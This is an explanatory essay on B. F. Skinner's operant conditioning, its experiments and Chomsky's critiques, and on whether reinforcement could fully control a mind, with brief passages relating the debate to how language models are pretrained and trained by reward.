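# B. F. Skinner's operant conditioning and whether reinforcement could give total control of a mind

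## What operant conditioning is

Operant conditioning is learning in which the consequences of a behaviour change how often it recurs. A pigeon that gets grain for pecking a disc pecks it more, and when the grain stops, the pecking gradually stops too. The American psychologist B. F. Skinner (1904–1990) spent his career studying this process, first in rats and pigeons, and came to think that it also accounts for most of what people do. Since the 1940s, his readers have argued about whether someone who controlled all the consequences of a person's behaviour could make any mind they liked. The question has come back with AI systems, whose makers train them partly by reward.

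Skinner grew up in Susquehanna, a railroad town in Pennsylvania, tried and failed to become a novelist, and took a doctorate at Harvard in 1931. He taught in Minnesota and Indiana, then returned to Harvard in 1948 and stayed until he retired. His claims about designing societies and the nature of private thoughts made him famous outside psychology, but he based them on his laboratory work. *Burrhus Frederic Skinner*, a National Academy memoir, treats the importance of even that work as still in dispute.

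### Thorndike's law and what Skinner added

The central idea is older than Skinner. In the 1890s the American psychologist Edward Thorndike shut cats in boxes that they could open by working a latch. At first a cat clawed and pushed at everything. Over repeated trials it made the movement that opened the door sooner and sooner, until it got out almost at once. Thorndike saw no need to suppose that the cat had reasoned out the solution. In *Animal Intelligence*, Thorndike (1911) called this principle the law of effect. Responses that bring an animal satisfaction at once or soon afterwards become more firmly connected with the situation, and so more likely when it recurs, while those that bring discomfort become less likely. The greater the satisfaction or discomfort, the greater the change.

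Thorndike defined a satisfying state as one that the animal does nothing to avoid and often acts to reach or keep. It need not be good for the animal, and his human examples were overeating and drunkenness. Timing mattered greatly. He wrote that a cat whose door opened one second after it turned a button would learn quickly, while a cat that had to wait five hundred seconds would almost certainly never learn. Hearst explains that Thorndike saw reward as a kind of catalyst that stamps in a bond between a situation and a response. On this account, the cat forms no expectations and simply becomes inclined to make that movement in that place.

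Skinner kept Thorndike's law of effect but dropped the talk of satisfaction and described only events and their effects on behaviour. He also thought the time a cat took to escape from a box was a poor measure of learning, because it depends on how many other things the cat might try in that particular box, and so may reflect the latch more than the cat's learning. He instead measured how often an animal performed a simple act that it could repeat thousands of times without tiring. He called such behaviour operant because it operates on the environment. An operant is a set of acts that share an effect, such as every movement that lifts the head above a certain line.

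The word also distinguishes the subject from the conditioning that the Russian physiologist Ivan Pavlov had studied in dogs. Pavlov sounded a tone and put food in a dog's mouth, and after enough pairings the tone alone made the dog salivate. The dog already salivated at the taste of food, so the training attached an old response to a new trigger. The food also came whatever the dog did, whereas in operant conditioning it depends on what the animal does. In one simple demonstration, Skinner watched a pigeon move about a box, picked a height that its head seldom reached, and opened a food tray whenever the head rose above it. Within a minute or two the bird was carrying its head high. It had happened to make the first stretch without any signal to trigger it. Unlike Pavlov's method, Skinner's can build acts that the animal has never performed.

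### The vocabulary, in one pigeon chamber

Skinner's standard apparatus was the operant chamber, or Skinner box. "The Experimental Analysis of Behavior" (*American Scientist*, 1957), a survey of his methods and results, describes one. A hungry pigeon stands in an aluminium box, facing a translucent disc that can be lit from behind in different colours. The pigeon is hungry, meaning that the experimenter has brought its weight well below what it would be with free access to food. The disc is part of an electric key that registers each peck. In an opening below, a tray of grain can appear for about four seconds. Outside the box, a pen runs along a paper tape and steps up a notch at each peck, so a steeper line means faster pecking.

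When pecking a key delivers grain to a tray, a single delivery straight after a peck raises the bird's rate of pecking. This is reinforcement, a consequence that makes the behaviour before it more frequent, whatever it feels like. To find out whether grain, praise or money reinforces a given creature's behaviour, an experimenter makes it depend on some act and counts how often the act occurs. Skinner conceded that it would be circular to then say that the pecking increased *because* grain is reinforcing, since calling grain reinforcing means only that it increases the pecking and does not explain why.

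Grain is positive reinforcement, because the peck adds something to the bird's situation. If the floor instead gives a shock and a peck switches it off, pecking will also increase. This is negative reinforcement, because the peck takes something away. People often mistakenly use the phrase to mean punishment, but negative reinforcement makes behaviour more frequent. The psychologist Murray Sidman devised a version for rats in which a shock came every 20 seconds unless the rat pressed a lever, and each press postponed the shock for another 20 seconds. When Skinner and his colleague W. H. Morse shortened the interval to eight seconds, a rat made about 14,000 responses in seven hours, reinforced only by the absence of shock.

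Punishment is a consequence that makes behaviour less frequent. The bird would peck less if each peck brought on the shock or took something away, such as the light it sees by. Skinner used half-minute blackouts in this way during training. But he distrusted punishment as a general method because he thought it suppresses behaviour for a while and has unwanted effects.

When the experimenter disconnects the food tray, the bird keeps pecking for some time. It may turn away from the key, cooing and flapping its wings, and then return to it. It pecks less and less until the rate falls to its original level or below. This decline of a learned behaviour after reinforcement stops is called extinction. Time alone has much less effect. Skinner tested pigeons six years after their last training, about half a pigeon's natural life, and they still pecked a good deal before stopping.

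The experimenter reconnects the tray and puts a light behind the disc. When the light is green, pecks bring grain; when it is red, they bring nothing. The bird soon learns to peck only when the light is green. The green light has become a discriminative stimulus, a signal that reinforcement is available. It makes a peck more likely but does not force one the way food in the mouth forces saliva. The experimenter can now raise or lower the rate of pecking in an instant by changing the colour. Skinner and his collaborator Charles Ferster once put nine patterns of pecking under the control of nine patterns on the disc. In *How to Teach Animals*, a 1951 article for people who wanted to try this at home, Skinner suggested a party trick based on the same principle. The trainer prints PECK on one card and DON'T PECK on another, then rewards pecks at the first with grain and follows pecks at the second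 with a blackout. The pigeon will appear to read and obey, though it needs only to have learned to tell the two printed shapes apart.

An animal that learns a behaviour in one situation also shows it in similar situations, which is called generalisation. Norman Guttman and his colleagues at Duke University measured this by training pigeons to peck at a yellowish-green light (550 nanometres). They then stopped giving food and showed the birds other colours for equal lengths of time. The pigeons pecked fastest at the original colour. A shift of only 10 nanometres lowered the rate considerably, and the rate fell more gradually towards red than towards violet. Anyone who trains a behaviour in one setting can expect it to be weaker in a different one.

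### Shaping

A trainer can reinforce only what an animal actually does, and a pigeon new to the box may not peck the disc for hours, days or weeks. Shaping removes the wait. It means building a new behaviour by reinforcing closer and closer approximations to it. For the peck, Skinner's procedure ran like this:

1. Give grain whenever the bird turns slightly towards the disc, from anywhere in the box. It soon turns that way more often.
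2. Hold back the grain until the bird makes a small movement towards the disc.
3. Reinforce only positions nearer and nearer to it.
4. When the bird is standing close, reinforce only a slight forward movement of the head.
5. Reinforce only contact between beak and disc.

All this takes two or three minutes with a hungry bird that is used to the tray. It works because behaviour varies from moment to moment. Reinforcing the rarer versions shifts the whole range, so the bird begins to do things slightly beyond anything it did before, and the trainer then requires that new behaviour. In the head-raising demonstration, the pigeon was soon raising its head above lines higher than the one Skinner had picked. He noticed an exception in the last step of the pecking procedure. The peck appears whole rather than developing gradually from leaning forward, and he allowed that it might be inherited. He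 thought such ready-made units were rare in vertebrates.

The timing of a reinforcer matters more than its size. Skinner warned that a delay of even one second destroys much of the effect, and nobody can get food to a dog that fast. The trainer therefore begins by making a conditioned reinforcer, a signal that reinforces because food has regularly followed it. Skinner recommended a toy "cricket" that clicks. The trainer clicks, tosses a scrap of food, waits half a minute, and repeats this until the dog turns at the click and goes straight to where the food lands. The click can then mark the exact instant of the right movement. To get the dog to touch a cupboard handle with its nose, the trainer clicks first for any movement at all, then for turning to the cupboard, then for approaching it, then for bringing the nose near the handle. If the trainer withholds the click too long, the dog may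 stop even facing the cupboard, and the trainer has to retrain that step. Skinner estimated that the training would take a beginner about five minutes.

Skinner's first book, in 1938, described experiments on successive approximation, but he did not shape an animal by hand until 1943, on the top floor of a flour mill in Minneapolis, according to Peterson's *A day of great illumination* (2004). He, Guttman and another psychologist, Keller Breland, were working there on a wartime project for the food company General Mills when they got a pigeon to swipe at a ball. In a recollection that the B. F. Skinner Foundation posted from *Cumulative Record* (2022), Skinner said that the result amazed them and that Breland gave up a promising academic career to train animals commercially. Within about a decade, *LOOK* magazine published photographs of shaping, which Peterson reprinted in *The World's First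 Look at Shaping* (2001).

In a 1951 article, Skinner described pigeons that picked out the card matching a sample or pecked the printed name of a card's suit, and chickens and small dogs that played tunes of four or five notes on a toy piano. He thought the trainer's skill limited what could be taught as much as the animal's did. He went further and wrote that, under proper laboratory control, "the behavior of the organism is fully determined". That claim is much easier to defend for a hungry pigeon in a bare box, where the apparatus counts only one act, than for an animal that can go elsewhere and get food in other ways.

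Shaping can happen unintentionally. Skinner's example was a busy mother who ignores her child's quiet requests but answers when the child raises its voice. The child gets louder on average, the mother gets used to the new level, and then she answers only even louder requests. Skinner thought she teaches the child to be annoying about as efficiently as if she were doing it on purpose.

### Schedules of reinforcement

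Few acts outside the laboratory are reinforced every time, and much of Skinner's most detailed work, a good part of it with Ferster, concerned occasional reinforcement. A schedule of reinforcement is the rule that determines which responses bring the reinforcer. The rule can depend on the number of responses (a ratio schedule) or the time since the last delivery (an interval schedule), and that number or time can be fixed or vary around an average.

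| Schedule | When a peck brings grain | How the pigeon pecks |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed ratio | After a set number of pecks, such as every 50th | Fast, with a pause after each delivery |
| Variable ratio | After an unpredictable number of pecks | Very fast and steady, with little pausing |
| Fixed interval | At the first peck after a set time, such as 10 minutes | Hardly at all after a delivery, then faster and faster until the next |
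| Variable interval | At the first peck after an unpredictable time | At an even, moderate rate |

Piecework pay is a fixed-ratio schedule, and Skinner noted that employers like the output while unions object to the strain. Slot machines run on a variable-ratio schedule. A pigeon on such a schedule may peck five times a second for hours, and Skinner reported in *American Scientist* that animals will keep responding even when the food provides less energy than the work uses. On a variable-interval schedule averaging five minutes, pigeons have pecked two or three times a second for as long as fifteen hours without pausing for more than fifteen or twenty seconds.

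The schedules have different effects because food arrives at different points in the bird's pecking. On an interval schedule, time counts toward the next reinforcement even while the bird rests, so a peck after a pause is especially likely to produce food, and this reinforces pausing too. On a ratio schedule, resting brings the food no closer, and food tends to arrive in the middle of a burst of pecks. Ferster and Skinner tested this explanation by altering a variable-interval schedule. The pecking rate dropped immediately when they gave food only for pecks that followed a pause of about three seconds, and rose immediately when they gave it only for pecks within short, rapid bursts.

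Ratio schedules can also break down. An experimenter can raise the requirement from ten pecks per food delivery to fifty and then to a hundred, even though the bird would not have kept pecking if it had started at a hundred. Morse and R. J. Herrnstein got as far as 900. Past some limit, the bird takes long pauses between runs of pecks and eventually stops. Interval schedules correct for this, because a bird that slows down needs fewer pecks to get its next meal.

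People can produce the same curves. James Holland, at the Naval Research Laboratories, sat a subject in a dark room with a dial whose pointer sometimes strayed from zero. The subject had to reset the pointer but could see the dial only by pressing a button that lit it for a fraction of a second. When the pointer strayed every three minutes, after a few hours the subject seldom looked just after a reset and looked more and more often as the interval went on, much like a pigeon on a fixed-interval schedule. Skinner took this as evidence that schedules work alike across species. But the setting helped, because doing one dull task in a dark room without a clock is about as close as a person comes to the pigeon's situation.

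For anyone who hopes to control behaviour, the most useful discovery about schedules is that a pigeon rewarded intermittently keeps pecking after the grain stops, while one rewarded for every peck gives up fairly soon. After long training at 900 pecks per delivery, one of the Harvard birds went back into the chamber with the food tray disconnected. It pecked 73,000 times in the first four and a half hours, or between four and five times a second.

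The usual explanation is that a bird rewarded only occasionally takes longer to detect that the rewards have stopped. If every peck has produced grain, the first one that doesn't is unlike anything in training. If only one in 900 has, hundreds of unrewarded pecks in a row are normal, and the bird has no early sign of a change. This can hardly be the whole explanation, since 73,000 pecks without grain amounts to about eighty missed deliveries. The bird may also have kept pecking because the grain in training always came at the end of a long unrewarded run, so that going unrewarded had become one of the circumstances in which pecking eventually works. Either way, a controller with few rewards gets more lasting behaviour by giving them occasionally than by giving one for every response.

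### The "superstition" experiment

In all these procedures the experimenter makes the food depend on the act. Skinner's 1948 paper *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* reported what happened when it did not. He reduced eight pigeons to 75 per cent of their well-fed weight and put each in a cage for a few minutes a day. A clock swung a food hopper into reach every 15 seconds and held it there for five, whatever the bird was doing. Six of the birds developed rituals so distinct that two observers could agree perfectly when counting them. One bird turned anticlockwise around the cage, two or three times between feeds. One kept thrusting its head into an upper corner. One tossed its head as though lifting an invisible bar. Two swung the head and body from side to side, and one made brushing movements towards the floor without touching it.

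Skinner attributed this to accident. The bird happens to be doing something when the hopper appears, and the food makes that act a little more likely. The next delivery is only 15 seconds away, so the bird has a good chance of repeating the act at the right moment, which strengthens it further. Psychologists commonly call this adventitious reinforcement (Steele, 2019). In one bird, which got food only once a minute, a sharp movement of the head to the left grew over many hours into a sideways hop. After Skinner stopped the food, the bird hopped more than 10,000 times before the response was nearly gone. The hop returned when he resumed the timed feeding. After he extinguished it again, the bird developed a different ritual, walking about the cage. Skinner compared this behavior to card players' rituals for changing their luck and to a bowler who keeps twisting an arm after releasing the ball.

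If the explanation is right, reinforcement strengthens whatever behavior came just before it, and the animal doesn't need to understand what causes what. Skinner later counted the effect among the best evidence for the power of operant conditioning, and he suspected that people challenged it for that reason. The B. F. Skinner Foundation quotes the passage from *Upon Further Reflection*.

The main challenge came from Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*. They gave four pigeons food on a timer, either every 12 seconds or at varying intervals that averaged about eight seconds. Some of the birds had more than a hundred daily sessions. Simmelhag recorded what each bird did, second by second. Soon after a feed, when no more food was due, the birds turned, flapped their wings or sidled along the wall. These "interim activities" varied from bird to bird. As the next feed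 came due, each bird settled into a "terminal response" that lasted until the food arrived. All four birds ended up with the same terminal response, pecking at the wall that held the feeder.

Skinner's account has trouble explaining how pecking took over. In the early sessions, three of the four birds spent most of their time with their heads in the feeder opening, so they were most often doing this when the food came. By his account, the behaviour should have grown stronger, but it vanished abruptly and pecking replaced it. In one bird the change came between the seventh and eighth sessions, and that bird had not pecked in the earlier ones. Pigeons eat by pecking, so the approach of food seemed to have brought out feeding behaviour, much as Pavlov's tone brought out saliva. Staddon and Simmelhag thought this second account was incomplete too, partly because it does not explain why the birds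 aimed their pecks at the wall.

They also ran a version in which the bird had to peck a key to get the food. The sequence of behaviour between feeds was much the same as before. They suggested that on interval schedules, the requirement to peck may do little more than fix where the bird pecks. This makes the standard pigeon experiment much weaker evidence of what reinforcement can do, but it applies only to pecking for grain. The arrival of food would not by itself lead a chicken to play four notes on a toy piano.

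In *The Basis of Superstitious Behavior*, Timberlake and Lucas (1985) used Skinner's timings, giving pigeons five seconds of food every 15 seconds. In their first experiment, all four birds behaved almost identically from the first sessions onwards. They bobbed their heads, stepped from side to side and bumped their breasts against the wall that held the hopper, but none pecked it. This result fitted neither side's explanation, because accidental reinforcement should have given each bird its own ritual, and a simple transfer of the eating response should have produced pecks. When the hopper was in the floor, in the middle of a large chamber, the birds circled it in a way that resembled foraging on the ground. Timberlake and Lucas concluded that frequent food triggers parts of the pigeon's ordinary food-seeking behaviour, and that the surroundings help determine which parts. Prior training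 and deliberate reinforcement could alter the patterns, but only within limits. Several of the rituals Skinner described, including the pendulum swing, look like parts of this common routine.

Skinner did not give way. In another extract posted by the B. F. Skinner Foundation, he said he was "quite sure of my original observation" and had often repeated it as a lecture demonstration. Such a demonstration shows that a hungry pigeon will do something odd between feeds, which nobody denied. The dispute is over whether the odd behaviour varies from bird to bird as it would if it arose by accident, and here the systematic counts support his critics, at least for what the birds do as the food comes due. The basic finding still holds that a consequence which depends on an act will change how often the act occurs. But the pigeon already has a range of behaviour when it enters the box, and the arrival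 of food alone brings out some of it before any particular act has produced food.

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also has a large stock of behaviour before anyone rewards it. The model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, usually a word or part of a word. It writes by picking a piece, adding it to the text and repeating the step. What it writes depends on its weights, typically billions of numbers that nobody sets by hand. In pretraining, the first stage, an algorithm repeatedly compares the model's predictions with the words that actually come next in large amounts of text, and adjusts the weights slightly to make those words more probable. By the end the model can continue almost any kind of writing, helpful or malicious, in many voices. Developers then train it further, in part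 by reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The model produces an answer, a person or a program scores it, and an algorithm changes the weights accordingly. The score is a number used to calculate that change, so the model doesn't need to be hungry, as an animal rewarded with grain does.

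## The argument that reinforcement could control a whole mind

The claim that reinforcement can control someone may mean any of three things. Observed control is getting the wanted behaviour in situations that the controller watches and rewards. General control is getting it in new or unwatched situations as well. Control of motives is determining what the person wants, and so why they behave as they do. People who fear that a controller could totally control a mind mostly fear control of motives, but nearly all the pigeon experiments demonstrate observed control.

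In The New York Review of Books in December 1971, the linguist Noam Chomsky attacked Skinner with an example that separates control of observed behaviour from control of what a person believes and wants. Suppose that someone under a credible threat of torture says repeatedly that the earth stands still. If he is an astronomer, the torturer has perfect control of his observed behaviour but has not changed his beliefs, and the astronomer still wants only to avoid torture. He may tell friends at supper that the earth moves. If the torturer hires enough informers, the astronomer will watch his words at supper too, and he will behave as required almost everywhere, still out of fear. Chomsky quotes Skinner's own remark that people behave well without visible supervision in a state that turns all its citizens into spies.

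### The premises

The argument for total control runs as follows:

1. What a person does depends entirely on their genes and their history of reinforcement.
2. Thinking and wanting are behaviour too, so they have the same causes.
3. A controller can arrange the reinforcement.
4. What a person learns carries over to new situations and lasts.

Therefore a controller can produce any mind.

Skinner never put the argument in this form, but he asserted something close to each premise, mostly in *Science and Human Behavior* (2014), a textbook first published in 1953, and in *Beyond Freedom and Dignity*, a 1971 book for general readers. He also qualified the premises, and the conclusion does not follow if some of those qualifications are included. Even without them, the conclusion is too strong, because the first premise mentions genes, and arranging someone's reinforcement does not change their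 genes. The most that could follow is that a controller can produce any mind that a given person's genes allow.

In 1953 Skinner treated determinism as a working assumption. He argued that nobody can apply scientific methods to a subject that moves about capriciously, so a scientist of behaviour has to assume that what people do results from conditions one could specify. By 1971 he sounded surer. In the B. F. Skinner Foundation's extracts from *Beyond Freedom and Dignity*, he predicted that, as science progresses, the environment will take over, one by one, the functions of "autonomous man", his name for the inner self that supposedly chooses freely. Chomsky answered that scientists cannot know in advance what they will discover. Relying on determinism in research does not show that it is true, and someone with full details of a person's genes and history might still be able to predict very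 little of what that person does.

One of Skinner's examples was a person alone in a room with a glass of water. Ordinarily an observer can say only how likely the person is to drink. But Skinner wrote that after severe enough deprivation, we could be "absolutely sure" the person would drink. He was surely right, but the certainty comes from making one need so strong that nothing else about the person matters, and it doesn't help predict what they will do after drinking.

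Skinner believed that people's behaviour depends partly on inheritance. He cited the large differences between species as evidence, and pointed out that nobody can manipulate inheritance after an individual's conception. A controller who knows a person's inherited limits can choose techniques more intelligently but cannot remove the limits. Skinner had conceded by 1953 that inheritance limits control, before animal trainers reported inherited behaviour disrupting what they had taught.

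### Thoughts as private behaviour

The second premise comes from radical behaviourism, Skinner's philosophy, which treats thoughts and feelings as behaviour with causes in the environment. *What John B. Watson Meant to B. F. Skinner*, a history of a 1979 symposium, dates Skinner's formulation of it to the 1940s. People often confuse it with the position of some other behaviourists, who refused to discuss thoughts at all on the ground that science requires observers to agree and only one person can observe a given thought. Skinner objected that this position still accepts a separate mental world and merely declares it off limits. In his view, an inflamed tooth stimulates a person in essentially the same way as a hot stove, except that nobody else can feel the tooth. He called such things private events and thought that only their privacy made them unusual.

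Skinner then had to explain how people learn to talk about their inner states. A child learns to say "red" because adults can see the red thing too, and approve of the word only when it fits. They cannot feel the child's toothache, so they go by what they can see, such as a damaged tooth, a hand on the jaw or crying, and teach the child to say "my tooth aches" on those occasions. Later the ache alone prompts the words. Other words for feelings first describe public things and are then applied to feelings that resemble them. Both methods are unreliable, because the visible signs and the private event do not always occur together. Skinner drew the odd but consistent conclusion that other people teach us to know ourselves, and that we know our inner states only as well as they were able to teach us.

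Skinner held that much thinking is talking to oneself. A speaker is also a listener, so even speech that nobody else can hear has effects on the speaker that can reinforce it. He explained other kinds of thinking, such as seeing something that is not there, in the same way, as responses that earlier conditioning has made likely.

Skinner held that thoughts do very little to cause behavior, and this claim matters most for the control argument. Suppose a man hears the dinner bell, thinks of dinner and salivates. In Skinner's view, the bell and the man's history with it produce both the thought and the saliva. He saw no evidence that the thought causes the salivation. He believed that a private event is at best a link in a causal chain that starts outside the person, and usually not even that. If he was right, someone who wants to change an action can ignore the thoughts that accompany it and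 change the outside causes. Skinner saw no reason why teachers could not teach thinking itself by the same means.

Skinner's account of wanting was more abrupt. In *Beyond Freedom and Dignity* he wrote that a person wants something if he acts to get it when the occasion arises. By this definition, anyone who determined what a person would do on every possible occasion would also have determined what the person wants, so controlling motives would require nothing beyond complete control of behavior. This gives Skinner a decent answer to the case of the astronomer. The torturer has trained a response to torturers, but the astronomer will speak differently in other company, and for Skinner this difference is what we mean by saying that he hasn't changed his mind.

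Chomsky thought the definition plainly false. People pursue things they do not want out of duty, and conscience stops them from pursuing things they do want. A follower of Skinner can reply that the dutiful person wants to do their duty, and that conscience is part of the occasion. Chomsky responded that one can save any definition this way, by emptying it of content. I think he is right about the definition, but a controller faces the same practical problem on either view. To know whether he had changed the astronomer's motives, the torturer would have to know how the astronomer acts when he feels no threat, which is hard for a torturer to find out.

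The toothache creates a similar problem, because a controller can reinforce only what he can detect. Skinner observed that nobody can successfully challenge a person who pleads a headache to avoid an unpleasant task, or a student who is corrected and insists he meant to say the right thing. Beliefs are no easier to check than headaches. If a controller rewards people for professing a belief, he reinforces the professing, whether or not they are sincere. Skinner expected instruments to reduce this problem. Silent speech, for instance, can show up as slight movements of the speech organs, which an amplifier might make public. The chapter explains how the environment could shape thoughts, but also why a controller without such an instrument would have trouble targeting them.

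### Who arranges the reinforcement, and for how long

Skinner was careful about the third premise, that a controller can arrange the reinforcement. He wrote that we can control behaviour to the extent that we can manipulate its causes, and he thought that extent was already considerable. Prisons, armies and nurseries control most of a person's surroundings, while employers control wages, schools control grades, and advertisers have weaker control that is harder to identify. He took this as enough to justify using laboratory principles to interpret daily life. That claim is much weaker than the claim that anyone controls all of another person's reinforcers.

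One reason nobody controls a whole mind is that people resist those who try to control them, which Skinner called countercontrol. If a fallen branch forces us off the pavement, we walk round it, but if a group of idlers does, we may well get angry. Skinner explained the difference by reinforcement, since anger has sometimes got people out of the way but has never moved a branch. Someone who tries to control many people is likely to face countercontrol from all of them, and even a tyrant usually yields to the group in the end. The group can also make people ashamed to control others, so that they hold back before anyone resists them. A controller who succeeds too well also weakens himself, as a government does when its propaganda leaves it dependent on ignorant citizens.

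Skinner did not think countercontrol was a satisfactory safeguard. In a later remark from *Reflections on Behaviorism and Society*, which the B. F. Skinner Foundation quotes, he called it effective but said that it leads at best to "a kind of uneasy equilibrium". It also depends on people noticing the control and minding it. By his account they mostly resist force and obvious exploitation, though some object to any deliberate control once they recognise it. A controller who uses rewards, and whose subjects like the results, will meet much less opposition. In *Science and Human Behavior* he quoted the psychotherapist Carl Rogers, who worried that people are least likely to realise they are accepting control when it is subtle and well meant. Resistance is also behaviour, so if the first two premises are true, a controller with enough power could train it out of people. Countercontrol therefore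 explains why ordinary controllers fall short, but it doesn't show that total control is impossible.

Skinner gave the least support for the last premise, that learning carries over and lasts. In *Science and Human Behavior* he says in passing that people's new ideas get some of their strength from induction, his word for generalisation, and that extinction takes a long time. His pigeons still pecked six years after training. But extinction also counts against the premise, because behaviour eventually stops unless something maintains it. A controller who has trained someone to behave as desired by the age of twenty must keep rewarding that behaviour, or rely on the rest of the world to reward it.

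Carrying training over to new situations is harder still. Guttman could use wavelength to measure how far a new colour was from the one his pigeons had learned, but nobody has a comparable scale for situations that call for loyalty or honesty. A trainer who rewards a child for owning up to a broken window may be teaching the child to be honest, to own up when there are witnesses, or to own up only about windows. Calling the result "generalisation" does not explain which of these the child has learned. Chomsky had made this point about language, where almost every sentence presents a new case.

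### Chomsky's review of *Verbal Behavior*

If reinforcement controls a whole mind, it has to control what people say. Skinner worked on this for more than twenty years and published the result as *Verbal Behavior* in 1957. He wanted to explain speech with the terms he had used for animals, and he wrote that recent work had extended the laboratory methods to people without serious modification. Chomsky, then a young linguist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reviewed the book in *A Review of B. F. Skinner's Verbal Behavior* (1959). He accepted that the terms have a clear meaning in the experimental box, where the experimenter defines a response as a recorded press of the bar and the reinforcer as a food pellet. He argued that outside the box the terms apply to almost nothing people say if we read them strictly, and that if we read them loosely they are only new names for ordinary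 words like "want" and "refer".

In his best-known example, someone looks at a painting and says "Dutch", and Skinner explains that subtle properties of the picture control the response. But the viewer might have said that it clashes with the wallpaper or hangs too low, or asked whether anyone remembers last summer's camping trip. For each remark, Skinner could name some other property as the stimulus. Because he could always find one, we learn what the stimulus was only after we hear the response, so we cannot use it to predict the response, let alone produce it.

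Chomsky thought Skinner's use of "reinforcement" was even worse. Skinner wrote that the effect of an artist's work on other people reinforces the artist, and that readers centuries later reinforce a writer. He also wrote that children reinforce themselves by making aeroplane noises, and that a person can find it reinforcing to hear their own name when nobody has spoken it. Chomsky pointed out that in cases like these the reinforcing event may never reach the person, and need not even exist, as long as the person imagines it or hopes for it. Saying that something reinforces a person then means only that they like it, want it, or wish it were so.

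A controller can follow the instruction "arrange the reinforcement" when the reinforcer is grain, because the controller can weigh grain and withhold it. If the thought of readers not yet born keeps a novelist writing, the controller has nothing to withhold. And if "reinforcement" covers everything a person might like or hope for, the claim that reinforcement governs all behaviour means only that people do what they in some sense want to do, which gives a controller no technique for controlling them.

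Chomsky also denied that children need anyone to reward their speech. A young child of immigrants may quickly pick up a second language from other children in the street, with perfect pronunciation, while the parents work hard at it and never master its subtleties. He also cited animal experiments in which learning seemed to happen without the usual rewards. Monkeys, for example, learned to tell objects apart when their only reward was thirty seconds of looking out of a window.

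In 1967 Chomsky wrote, in a preface to a reprint of the review, that he knew of no attempt to answer it. The best-known answer came in 1970 from Kenneth MacCorquodale, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota. MacCorquodale said that Skinner had offered a hypothesis that speech obeys the same laws as other operant behaviour. The hypothesis might be unproved, he argued, but it was not empty, because an experimenter can change the consequences of speaking and see whether the speech changes. He also denied that Skinner's terms were just paraphrases, since "reinforcement", unlike "wanting", refers to events that an investigator could look for and vary. He complained that Chomsky had spent much of the review attacking other people's behaviourism. Chomsky used the animal experiments largely to attack the theory that rewards work by reducing a drive such as hunger, and he admits in a parenthesis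 that Skinner rejected that theory.

This last complaint seems fair to me. By Skinner's definition, a view from a window is a reinforcer if it makes monkeys work, so the monkeys didn't contradict his theory. The defence of *Verbal Behavior* as a hypothesis is reasonable too, and Skinner had presented the book as an interpretation of everyday facts rather than a report of experiments. But this defence doesn't support the argument for total control, because that argument requires a law that already covers what people say, and MacCorquodale was defending a proposal that somebody might test.

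Later opinion has mostly favoured Chomsky. *How Much of Language Acquisition Does Operant Conditioning Explain?* treats the question as still open, but notes that textbooks often present the debate as if Chomsky won. It also grants that Skinner overstated his case, for instance by extending his analysis to a Shakespeare sonnet. *A Modern Collaborative Behavior Analytic Approach to Incidental Naming* reports that Skinner's *Verbal Behavior* inspired far less basic research than his animal work, but became fundamental to behavioural methods of teaching language to young children with developmental delays. Reinforcement can evidently help to teach some speech, but this doesn't show that most children learn to speak that way.

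### What language models change in the dispute

*How Much of Language Acquisition Does Operant Conditioning Explain?* summarises one of Chomsky's arguments, that some regularities of grammar cannot be discerned from the surface of language alone. One example is the connection between a statement and the matching question, which puts the words in a different order. Language models routinely handle such questions, although their makers write no rules of grammar into them and they get only text in pretraining. At least one kind of learner can therefore find these regularities in text, so it is wrong to claim that none could.

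That does not vindicate Skinner, because pretraining is not reinforcement. The target word is the same whatever word the model would have chosen, so its choices have no consequences. Pretraining looks more like the learning Chomsky described in 1959, when he wrote that a child may pick up much of its vocabulary and feel for sentences from television, reading and listening to adults. The models also do not show how children learn. A large model trains on vastly more text than any child hears, and it has never used words to get something it needed, as a child does when asking for milk.

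Chomsky also wrote in the 1959 review that to predict what a complex organism "(or machine)" will do, one would expect to need to know its internal structure as well as what has happened to it. The remark still applies to language models, since developers can have a complete record of a model's training text and still have to run the model to find out what it will write.

### The science behind *Beyond Freedom and Dignity*

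By 1971 Skinner was proposing to apply his science to whole societies. In *Beyond Freedom and Dignity* he argued that belief in autonomous man had become an obstacle. He thought the struggle for freedom had been useful when people were escaping from tyrants and punishments, but had taught them to oppose all control, even when it does no harm. He treated dignity as the credit people receive for what they do. In his view, we admire people most when we cannot see why they acted as they did, so better explanations leave less to admire. In the B. F. Skinner Foundation's extracts, he concedes that this makes the scientific view seem demeaning. He wanted a "technology of behavior" to deal with problems such as overpopulation and pollution, and would judge a culture's practices by whether they helped it survive.

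In his essay in The New York Review of Books, Chomsky mainly examined whether there was any science behind this. He did not dispute Skinner's experiments, but he could find no evidence in the book for Skinner's speculations about people. Skinner had told his readers that they did not need to know the details of the scientific analysis, and had not given any. The technology he offered often just restated the problem. For overpopulation, for example, he suggested that we change our practices to induce people to have fewer children. Chomsky compared him to a physicist who announces, because of something he has done in his laboratory, that windmills will meet all of humanity's energy needs.

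The charge is hard to answer because very little connected Skinner's laboratory results with the design of a society, apart from his confidence that the same principles must apply.

Skinner regarded persuasion as a weak form of control that works by pointing to things people associate with good consequences. Chomsky replied that if persuasion were only this, an argument would persuade us just as well with its steps in random order. An argument persuades a rational person because its conclusion follows, and Skinner's system has no way of describing that. Persuasion can also be strong. A doctor who explains convincingly that smoking will kill you may change your behaviour more than any arrangement of rewards.

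Skinner had more to say about this than Chomsky allowed. In *Science and Human Behavior* he described how an instructor can change a pupil's behavior just by pointing out an existing consequence, as when a golf teacher explains that a different swing won't slice the ball. The doctor does something similar. But this account still doesn't explain why good arguments should work better than bad ones. It also suggests that a controller's power over a thinking person has a limit that doesn't apply to a pigeon, since the person can check whether the consequences are real.

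Chomsky accepted that threats and rewards give observed control over behaviour. A tyrant who decides who eats can get most people to obey. But Chomsky argued that these people choose to obey, which differs from the way a body falls under the laws of physics. He denied that Skinner had shown anything about motives.

### Whether control is unavoidable

Skinner also had an argument that does not depend on anybody having total power. He held that control goes on all the time, so people should design it. "We all control, and we are all controlled," he wrote. Rogers, for example, tried to avoid controlling his patients by intervening as little as possible and letting them find their own solutions. Skinner asked where those solutions would come from. A patient with a good upbringing and some practical wisdom picked up from others may well find one, but a patient whom earlier controllers have damaged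 may have no acceptable solution to find. A therapist who declines to control the patient leaves control to those who influenced the patient earlier. Skinner said similarly that in what we call a free society, agencies other than the government do the controlling, such as families, churches, schools and employers.

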